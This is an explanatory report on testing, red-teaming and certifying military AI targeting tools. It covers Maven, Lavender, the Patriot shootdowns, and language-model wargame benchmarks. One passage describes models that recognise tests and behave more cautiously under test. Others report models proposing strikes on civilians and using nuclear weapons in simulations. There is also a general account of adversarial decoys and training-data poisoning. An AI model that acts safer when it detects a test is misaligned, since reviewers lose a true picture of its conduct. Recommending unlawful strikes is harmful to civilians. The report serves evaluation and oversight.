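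Good weapons can also fail this test. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, with the same confidence, but they have to choose the number of trials and allowed failures before they start. If a munition fails on trial 250 and the team keeps testing until the total looks acceptable, the team can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence in the result.

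At $100,000 per munition, 2,995 live firings would cost about $300 million. Even an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 could mean nearly ten wrong attacks in a campaign of 10,000 strikes, so the tolerable rate should depend on how often the force expects to use the weapon.

### How war breaks the assumptions

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they are run under the conditions of real use, and that the system stays the same. These assumptions can hold approximately on a test range, but they seldom do in war.

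Trials are independent if a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. Suppose testers collect 300 images from 15 flights, 20 from each. Images from one flight share the same light, the same road and often the same truck, so if the model gets one right it will probably get the others right. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number from each flight and *r* is the correlation between errors within a flight. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 images provide about as much evidence as 29 independent ones. A perfect score then rules out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. In combat the dependence is worse, because every drone in the fleet may carry the same model, and a flaw that leads one drone to kill a family can lead others to do the same within days.

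The trials also have to match the places where the force will fight. If 280 of the 299 successful trials were on farmland and only 19 in a city, the full set still supports an overall failure rate below 1 in 100, but the city trials alone rule out only failure rates above about 15 per cent. The enemy can influence where the front moves, and if it moves into a city, the 15 per cent figure is the relevant one.

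Test results can stop being valid evidence when a design changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that hundreds of flight hours in prototypes of the T-7A, a training jet, cannot count towards its operational assessment because the design has changed so much. AI models change faster than aircraft, and even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, according to the Pentagon's manual. A range that manages 20 trials a day needs 15 days to complete 299 trials, so a developer who issues an update every two weeks will replace the software before the test has finished.

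### When fewer trials will do

Testers can sometimes prove the same thing with fewer trials if they know which conditions cause failures. Suppose a munition fails only in fog, and fog covers 1 per cent of missions. To show that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need only show that the rate in fog is below 1 in 10, which takes 29 failure-free trials instead of 2,995. This works only if fog is that rare and nothing else causes failures, and both claims need their own evidence.

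Results from an earlier version of the system can help if testers discount them. Suppose the previous version passed 1,000 trials without a failure. If testers judge each old trial to be worth a fifth of a new one, they already have 200 of the 299 failure-free trials required and need 99 more. If they judge it to be worth a twentieth, they need 249 more. No formula gives the right discount, but testers can get some guidance by running both versions on the same difficult images. If the two versions often disagree, the old results should not count towards the new version.

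Simulated trials should count as evidence only after the simulator has correctly predicted the results of individual live trials, including the failures. If it predicts 12 failures in 100 firings and the range produces 11, but in different firings, the simulator misrepresents why the munition fails even though the totals are close. Simulation seems more useful for choosing live trials than for replacing them. Engineers can simulate 50,000 cases, find the 300 where the munition comes closest to an error, and stage those as live trials.

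For some functions, engineers can get stronger evidence than they would from counting test results. The Department of Defense recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program always obeys a stated rule. For example, a short program that blocks attacks outside a box on the map is simple enough to prove correct, as long as the munition's position signal is accurate. Formal methods can't prove that a system will recognize an ambulance, because nobody can write a formal rule for what one looks like.

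### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that its pilot mistook for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

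The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of how the aircraft was descending. The criteria for that class were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, most of which Iraq did not have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond, probably because of a power failure. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on generic threats than on false alarms.

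In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of the Patriot air defence system. It judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles, counting nine successful engagements. It criticised how the system identified friendly aircraft, how batteries communicated with each other, and a largely automatic operating mode suited to a heavy missile attack that never came. Training exercises had already exposed the identification problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

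Investigators have disagreed about how much to blame the machine. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, emphasized that crews had learned to trust the automation without question. British investigators also cited the classification rules and the transponder. Both can be right, since better software would have avoided a mistake that a well-trained crew might have caught.

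Testing alone would probably have missed it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriot shot down two of them, or about 1 in 20,500. If testers had flown 500 friendly sorties past a battery under the same conditions, they would have had a 2.4 per cent chance of seeing at least one shootdown. The zero-failure rule would have required about 61,400 sorties without a shootdown. But of the Patriot's 11 engagements, nine were against missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. Reporting only one of these rates can make the system seem either almost perfect or plainly unfit.

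### What Project Maven scored

Project Maven has the longest public record of any American military AI, but its published accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week into the first combat trials in December 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus, reviewing Manson's book, writes that more than half of the detections in the early deployment were wrong.

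Both could be true because, as with the launcher software, a model can find most of the real vehicles even when most of its marks are wrong. Testers use "recall" for the share of real vehicles the model finds and "precision" for the share of its marks that are right. "Accuracy" in a news report may mean either of these or something else, so a buyer who hears only "80 per cent" cannot tell how many false marks the model makes.

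The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts appeared in February 2024, when Manson reported in Bloomberg on exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The analysts correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The report did not give the number of images, how long the analysts had, or how often the analysts or Maven reported a tank that was not there. It also gave no score for an analyst working with Maven, which is how the military says it uses the software.

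*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's 2026 book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks with missing turrets caused the software to make mistakes. Long after its deployment there, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, one pass over a town of 25 square kilometres produces 250 false detections, and if checkers catch 80 per cent of them, 50 remain.

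Bateman and Manson describe how engineers responded by gathering new satellite images from Ukraine and retraining the models overnight. The retraining very likely improved the models, but it also meant that the earlier test results were for software no longer in use. Manson adds that automatic target recognition aboard attack drones has not been successful so far. These figures date from before the newest models, and the Pentagon may have better results that it has not published. Outsiders lack concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not, which Manson gives as a reason for writing the book.

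Maven's supporters have examples in its favour. Just before one drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had already been in view for 40 seconds. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Faster software might protect civilians in such cases, and that possibility deserves a proper test. But this is one video, which the team chose after the event. By the zero-failure rule, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Kraus also quotes a Maven veteran's view, prompted by a friendly-fire incident in 2011, that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the machine did worse than humans in the 2024 tank figures.

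### The Lavender sample

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), in an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the people it had marked and found that it was right about a person's link to Hamas 90 per cent of the time. According to the officers, the army then approved Lavender for general use.

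The Israeli military denies this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Nobody has published the sample, so the 90 per cent figure rests on the officers' testimony.

Taken at face value, a 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people means 3,700 people wrongly marked. That rate is uncertain because it is estimated from a sample. If the sample had 300 people and 270 were correctly marked, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would put the true error rate between about 7 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not reduce the number of people wrongly marked.

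The range also depends on the list staying the same after the check, but the officers said the definition of an operative was sometimes broader and sometimes narrower. Suppose staff drew the sample from the 10,000 names with the strongest evidence, and commanders then accepted weaker evidence to add 27,000 more. If only 75 per cent of the additional names were right, 7,750 of the 37,000 would be wrong, but the sample would still show 90 per cent accuracy.

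The measured error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly tested for a link to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries, and such a link does not by itself make someone a lawful target. The officers said the software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a name with a militant. If checkers relied on the same phone records as the software, they could repeat its mistakes and count them as correct. A random sample of 300 might also include only 12 civil defence workers. Even if the checkers found no errors among those 12, the true error rate for that group could be as high as 22 per cent.

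Above all, the sample measured the accuracy of names on a list, not the results of strikes. It could not show whether the targeted man was at home, whether he still had the phone used to locate him, or who was in the next room. If 1,000 strikes on homes each killed five other people, then at 90 per cent accuracy 900 strikes would hit the intended person, and the 4,500 bystanders killed in those strikes would not count as errors. The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly marked because of a relative.

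### Testing for civilian harm directly

Most test scores count all errors equally, even though mistaking a burnt-out wreck for a rocket launcher wastes a missile, while mistaking a school bus for one could kill 20 children. The alternative is to multiply the number of errors of each kind by the number of civilians one such error would probably kill. The invented figures below compare two versions of the launcher software on the same test images.

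| What the software took for a launcher | Likely deaths if struck | Errors, version A | Errors, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt-out wreck | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Lorry or drilling rig | 3 | 20 | 12 |
| Ambulance | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| School bus | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| All errors | | 40 | 58 |
| Likely deaths if every error led to a strike | | 164 | 40 |

Version A has the better ordinary score but would kill about four times as many people. A buyer should see the raw counts as well as the weighted total, because the total depends on estimated deaths, which someone under pressure could adjust.

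Test results also need to be converted to real-life conditions, because testers have to include far more ambulances than a drone would normally see to learn how often it wrongly flags them. Suppose version A's six ambulance errors came from 200 ambulances, a rate of 3 per cent, and the drone will see an ambulance 50 times a month. It would then make 1.5 false flags a month, leading to about six deaths a month if nobody catches them.

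A weighted total lets an engineer offset more errors on ambulances with fewer on lorries and report an improvement. The law gives special protection to medical vehicles and to people who have surrendered, so each needs its own limit that gains elsewhere cannot offset. Groups whose results an average can hide also need their own limits. Testers should report results separately for drivers of long trucks, farmers working at night, displaced families on the road, and anyone else the impact assessment lists as exposed, as well as for markets, camps and open country. This is expensive. At 299 failure-free trials each, 20 groups need 5,980 trials, so the impact assessment should state which groups to test first.

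When a force uses software to look for bystanders, its tests should examine missed civilians separately. *AegisBench* (2026) tested models that find people from the air for search and rescue. Every model found more than 74 per cent of the people in clear conditions, but none found anyone when the exposure fell by 4.5 stops, which leaves about a twenty-third of the light. The screen gives no warning of this failure, so an officer who sees no one marked near a target cannot tell whether the area is empty or the software has stopped detecting people. Testers should therefore find the light level at which detection collapses, and engineers should make the software warn users when the light falls below it.

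Difficult test cases have to look as they do in war. An ambulance may be a private van with a cloth emblem on one side, invisible from above. A school may have 400 people sleeping in it during the holidays. Testers can deliberately leave such a school off the no-strike list and check whether a person or any software detects the omission before the strike. They can also hide a known number of role players indoors, ask staff for a casualty estimate, and compare it with the true number.

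*The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) suggests testing systems on thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks that both farmers and fighters drive. For language models that propose attacks, Callahan would test whether they offer a smaller munition or a different angle when a clinic is nearby, and whether they advise against a strike when the expected harm is excessive. The proposal is sensible, although Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. The clinic test would work better than the excessive-harm test, because lawyers often disagree about what is excessive and testers would have no agreed answer to mark against.

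Surrender is harder to test than identity, because a soldier who surrenders is still a soldier. Role players can raise their hands, wave a cloth, drop a rifle or lie wounded, at different distances and after the munition has launched. Testers should record the time from the gesture to the aborted attack. If the software needs eight seconds to abort and the munition is six seconds from impact, it will kill the person. A munition that cannot recognise surrender at all may have to be kept away from people.

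Armed forces can also use recordings of their own past strikes as test cases, which no contractor could stage. The test with the shepherd used one of them. A force could set aside every recorded strike in which investigators later found that civilians had died, keep these recordings from the developers, and test each new version of the system on them. It could add a random selection of strikes that harmed nobody, to count false alarms. This requires saving the recordings. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that when Maven's engineers tried to build software for hunting submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The collection can also include only deaths that someone investigated, so it will be weakest on people inside buildings, whom drone video tends to miss.

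## Red-teaming and stress tests

Red-teaming is a search for new failures, whereas recordings of past strikes reveal only errors that have already happened. Red-team members act as an enemy or a careless user might, or simulate unlucky circumstances. An ordinary tester might film 300 trucks of the kinds common around the town and count how many the launcher software mislabels. A red team might instead take one truck and vary its load, its angle and the light until the software labels it a launcher.

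The red team finds examples of how badly the system can fail, which others can then measure. Its results do not give a failure rate, because the team chose attempts that it thought would succeed. If 12 of its 40 attempts fool the software, that does not mean the software will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the team finds that the software mislabels drilling rigs with raised masts at dusk. Testers can film more rigs at dusk to learn how often this happens, and the people writing the impact assessment can find out how many crews work at that hour.

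In a stress test, testers make one condition harder in steps until performance collapses. They might raise the number of proposals an officer has to check each hour, or remove more and more of the incoming reports. A force can use the breaking point to set a limit on how it operates the system.

### Running an exercise

The organisers first define the harm that the red team should try to cause. A goal such as "get an officer to approve a strike on a civilian lorry" makes the team look for weaknesses in the software, the screen and the staff's routine together. The goal "fool the classifier" is too narrow, because an officer might catch the error.

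The team needs someone who understands the model, someone who has approved targets, and someone who knows how people live in the area. Engineers alone might not think of the farmers who carry irrigation pipes on long trailers. The organisers also decide how much the team may know. If the team has only what an enemy could see from a hillside, its tests show what an outsider could do. Access to the code and training data lets it find more flaws in the same time and imitate an enemy who has stolen a copy of the model.

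The rules should keep the exercise away from live weapons and real operations, and name a person who can halt it. The organisers should set the stopping point in advance, such as three weeks of work or 200 attempts. Otherwise a sponsor could end the exercise as soon as the findings become awkward. The team should record its failed attempts, since they show where it looked.

To grade a finding, the team considers how many people could die, how easily the failure could happen through enemy action or by chance, and whether the crew would notice in time. An attack that requires a laboratory and a stolen model may deserve a lower grade than an error that a muddy lorry can cause.

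Fixes are often too narrow. Suppose 20 pictures fooled the software, and engineers add them to its training data. The retrained model gets all 20 right but still fails on 7 of 20 new pictures of the same kind, so it has mostly learned the examples. A retest therefore needs to use new variants, preferably made by people who did not work on the fix, and to repeat the ordinary tests in case the fix caused other errors. Each finding also needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, or it may go unfixed, as the Patriot's identification problem did.

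The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon red-team its AI before deployment. Flaws are cheapest to fix at that stage, but a later update or a new enemy tactic can make the results out of date.

### Deceptive inputs and corrupted data

An enemy can fool a recognition model by changing how an object looks, for example with paint, a printed pattern or a decoy. It can also try to get altered examples into the training data, so that the finished model makes a mistake the enemy can exploit. A red team can test the checks on training data by adding marked false records to a copy of the data and seeing whether staff find them.

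DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on deceptive inputs. According to DARPA's *GARD*, attacks were getting better at beating defences while requiring less knowledge of the model. The programme offered a testbed called Armory, in which researchers can try a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the trial (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA has since passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office. A testbed like this is useful for comparing two models fairly, but passing it only shows that a model resisted attacks that were already known.

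It is also unclear how well these attacks work in war. Researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025). A pattern that fools a camera under steady light might fail on a dusty truck two kilometres away. DARPA concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", so a buyer has little reason for either alarm or confidence.

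DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team that can attack complete systems under more realistic conditions. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess fielded systems like this. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and laser ranging, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. Accounting for several sensors is harder for the red team than fooling one. For example, a wooden decoy may look right in a colour image but cold in a thermal one. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows about each system, to learn how much this helps an attacker.

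### Language models

The Pentagon has tried crowdsourced red-teaming on language models for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*). They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025). An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty (OrangeSlices AI, *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*).

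It is hard to judge the models from the total of 800 findings, about four per participant, because it could include both clumsy wording and errors that would kill a patient. The choice of participants was sensible, though, because a clinician can spot a dangerous omission that an engineer would miss. A similar exercise for targeting would need intelligence officers and people who know the region.

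*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether language models know the law of war, using 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics. The 21 models tested averaged between 81 and 95 per cent. One question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer of the three offered almost repeats the rule on proportionality. A model could choose it without being able to tell when a particular attack would break the rule.

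The results are worse when models have to apply the law. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them draft plans for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The models complied with the law in 31 to 92 per cent of the places where a legal limit applied. Versions of Meta's Llama 4 scored 94 per cent on Johns and colleagues' questions but 76 per cent here. Li and colleagues think most violations happened because a model failed to identify a limit that applied. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

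Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Compressing one small model to run on limited hardware cut its compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent, so a red team should attack the version that troops will carry. The scores are approximate because three of the nine language models under test also marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers.

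Simulated crises can show what a model recommends over many turns. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts with three older models. At least one attack on a civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, occurred in 17 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

Those percentages sound worse than they are, because each run involved many choices. Six simulated countries each picked three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 in all. The worst model chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per run, about 1.4 per cent of its actions. The menu also offered attacks on refugee camps as an ordinary option, which a human staff would not normally do. Still, 1.4 per cent would be far too high for a tool that proposes thousands of targets. Drinkall's rough estimate of the expected civilian deaths per strike, based on past attacks, also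 rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The deadlines may have caused the difference, but only some scenarios had them, so other details of those scenarios may have mattered too. Three moves amounted to all-out nuclear war, but two of them resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a cautious adviser.

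Models chose nuclear weapons far less often in a much larger study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. On questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, although it threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Both studies could be right, because Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, while Payne's models were trying to win a long contest. Neither study tested people on the same scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

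When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in five, a red team that asks once will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and one that asks five times will still miss it about a third of the time. Red teams should therefore repeat their questions. They should also test long conversations, since a model may give worse advice on the tenth turn than on the first.

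### Officers who trust the machine

A human check does little good if officers approve whatever the software recommends. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of deference in two experiments. Participants saw eight images flash past, each with a symbol for enemy or civilian, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

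| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. They trusted it even though it had told them it could make mistakes. But the task was not meant to resemble real targeting, and participants had to rely on a fading memory. A trained officer who can replay the video might be harder to mislead.

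*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of the easier trials. The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, but were more willing to change them when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

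Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. People who are usually right have less reason to change their minds. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, so greater familiarity with AI might explain some of the difference.

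Neither study shows what happens after eight hours of nearly perfect recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on consistently accurate automation more often than on automation whose accuracy varied. A red team can test for this by planting a plausible wrong target after 200 correct ones, near the end of a shift.

The force can then stress-test officers' checking by increasing their workload. Suppose officers catch 18 of 20 planted errors when they check ten proposals an hour, 16 at twenty an hour and 9 at forty. The force could limit the queue to twenty an hour or add staff. Engineers could also change the screen and repeat the test. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. These measures have reduced over-reliance in an experiment, but that experiment was about planning healthy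 meals, so they need a trial with targeting officers before anyone relies on them.

The team should also test whether officers ignore correct warnings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Training that only teaches officers to distrust the machine could make such mistakes more likely.

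### The whole unit

A unit can fail even if its software and its officers have each passed their tests. In a unit exercise, a normal staff uses the tool with its usual radios, maps and orders while the red team causes failures. For example, the team might cut the link to a munition just after launch. Observers would record whether the munition turns back, circles or continues to the target, and whether the crew knows which it will do. If a bus then enters the area, people could die if the crew guesses wrong.

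Reports can also conflict, as when a drone shows a launcher in one yard and an informant places it in the next. Li and colleagues found that language models handle such conflicts badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model's plans scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 when 40 per cent of it was missing, and 0.48 when contradictory reports replaced 40 per cent of it. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the conflict. An officer who reads only the model's summary may never learn that the sources disagreed, so the red team should check whether the decision-maker is told about the conflict.

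An enemy may also hide among civilians. The red team can park a launcher beside a clinic, move rockets in a farm lorry and send the crew through a crowded market. Role players should shop, work and drive as they normally would, including at awkward moments. The organisers must count waiting as a success when it is the right decision, because a unit scored only on destroyed launchers will learn to fire quickly. Some exercises should have no launcher at all, so that officers do not assume every search must end in a strike.

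### What a clean result is worth

A red team may find nothing because the system is sound or because the team missed its flaws. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a certain serious flaw. If a team that would detect the flaw 90 per cent of the time reports nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If the team would detect it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent. Organisers can estimate a team's ability by planting known flaws and counting how many it finds, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

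Armed forces often keep red-team findings secret, even from allies, because instructions for fooling a drone would help anyone facing it. But an ally that flies the same drone could then kill civilians through an error the first force already knows about. The first force could give allies a useful warning without revealing how to fool the drone, for example by telling them not to rely on this version to identify long trucks at dusk.

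Language models are also harder to test because some of them recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a new version of a model proposes fewer unlawful strikes in a simulated crisis than the old version did, but more often generates statements that it is in a test. Reviewers cannot tell from the lower number of strikes alone whether the new version is safer or is behaving better because it has recognised the test.

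A model may act more cautiously when it recognises a test than it would in real use. For example, it might urge restraint in a tidy scenario about "Nation A" but be less careful with a misspelled message about a real village. Red teams can make tests harder to recognise by copying real message formats, typing errors and workloads. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Reviewers will therefore still need to compare its test answers with logs from real use.

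### Questions for a red-team report

A reader who was not at the exercise can learn a good deal by asking for the details behind the headline result.

| Question | Answer that should worry the reader | More reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| What harm did the team try to cause? | Classifier errors | An approved strike on a civilian vehicle |
| Who was on the team? | The engineers who built the system | Outsiders, including a targeting officer and someone who knows the region |
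| What did they have access to? | A demonstration version for two days | The version due for fielding, with its code, for three weeks |
| Which attempts failed? | Nobody kept a record | A log lists all 200 attempts |
| Who operated the system? | Specialists with one target each | Ordinary officers at the end of a full shift |
| How did the team test language models? | One try per question | Repeated tries and long conversations, in realistic formats |
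| Do the fixes work? | The original attack now fails | New variants fail too, and ordinary performance has not dropped |

The reader should also ask which findings remain open, since the official who approves the system will have to decide whether to accept them.

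## Certification and the decision to field

Certification is a formal decision by a named authority that a given version of a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. An official deciding whether to certify a targeting system may receive an impact assessment, a legal opinion, thousands of test results and a red-team report with unresolved findings. The official needs to see how this evidence fits together and what is missing. An assurance case lays this out as a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

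### A small assurance case

The launcher-recognition software from the impact assessment now has its second sensor. Suppose the army tolerates at most one wrong target in every 20 that officers approve. The main claim is that version 4.2 stays within this limit when it searches farmland near the town in daylight and an officer checks every flag. This claim depends on three others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakness |
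|---|---|---|
| The software and second sensor flag at least 90 per cent of launchers and at most 75 in 10,000 harmless objects | Trials with local trucks, on images that the developer never saw | Few trucks carried unusual loads |
| Officers reject at least 88 per cent of false flags | Officers checking ten flags an hour at the end of a shift rejected 184 of 200 planted errors | They knew it was an exercise |
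| The army will use the software only in conditions like those of the trials | Map limits built into the software, and training records | Nobody ran trials near dusk |

The officers rejected 92 per cent of the 200 planted errors. With a sample that size, we can be 95 per cent confident only that they catch at least about 88 per cent. If 200 of 10,000 objects are launchers, the software correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags about 74 other objects. Officers who catch 88 per cent of the false flags would approve about nine of them along with the 180 launchers, so just under 5 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong.

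That leaves almost no margin. If launchers fall below about 187 in 10,000 objects, the main claim is false. With 50 launchers in 10,000, about 17 per cent of approved targets are wrong. The assurance case therefore has to state how common launchers must be for the claim to hold.

The missing trials near dusk are a more immediate problem. The red team found that drilling rigs with raised masts fooled the software in poor light, and testers have not yet measured how often this happens. The official could refuse the system, wait for the trials, or certify it only for use from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. If the official restricts the hours, engineers should make the software stop flagging outside them, so a tired crew does not have to remember the rule. The enemy may then start moving its launchers at dusk, which would give commanders a reason to ask the official to lift the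 restriction before the trials are done.

Nobody can determine from an assurance case whether one wrong target in 20 is acceptable. At that rate, 200 approved strikes could include ten attacks on the wrong people. The risk would still be rated high under the American safety standard, so someone with the authority to accept it has to sign for it.

People can also write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, the British term for a similar document. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. One remedy is to pay somebody to argue against the assurance case. For the launcher software, that person would use the same evidence to try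 to show that more than one in 20 approved targets will be wrong.

### What a certificate should fix

A certificate should be specific enough for a crew to tell whether today's mission falls within it. One that approves only "the launcher software" would soon cover a different model in a different place.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Software 4.2, its trained model and settings, and the camera and second sensor used in the trials |
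| Conditions of use | Farmland within 20 kilometres of the town, daylight as defined above, at least 187 launchers per 10,000 objects |
| Operators | Officers who have passed the planted-error test within six months, checking no more than ten flags an hour |
| Expiry | Six months from signature |
| Changes that void it | Retraining, a new sensor, a new type of target, a higher workload, or use outside the stated conditions |
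| Authority | The name of the official who accepted the remaining risk, with reasons |

A supplier can change a model without changing its version number, so the number is not enough to identify the software. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it before each mission. This check is harder when the model runs on a company's servers. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should help, but the memorandum does not define a material change, and a supplier might regard retraining a model as routine maintenance.

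An expiry date forces a new review, which can find changes that nobody has noticed. The six-month period for the launcher software is a guess, based on how quickly farm traffic changes with the seasons. If the period is too short, busy officials will probably renew certificates without looking at new evidence. Renewal should depend on fresh results, such as a check of recently approved targets.

### What American officials must verify

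The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has the most detailed public list of approval criteria for autonomous weapons. The criteria apply to weapons that need senior review, such as the loitering munition that searches a defined area for tanks. The launcher software would not need this review because an officer approves each of its targets.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
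|---|---|---|
| Who signs, besides the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations have shown that equipment, doctrine and training let people do so, and follow the law |
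| Limits of an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate criterion |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to them | No separate criterion |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
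| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in such conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate criterion | Training is adequate, and controls are easy to understand |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

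At the first review, officials would ask what the munition does when a strong wind carries it out of the box. At the second, they would want to see a normal crew launch it, follow its status and switch it off. The working group that advises on doubtful cases supports the officials at both reviews. All its members are government employees or serving troops.

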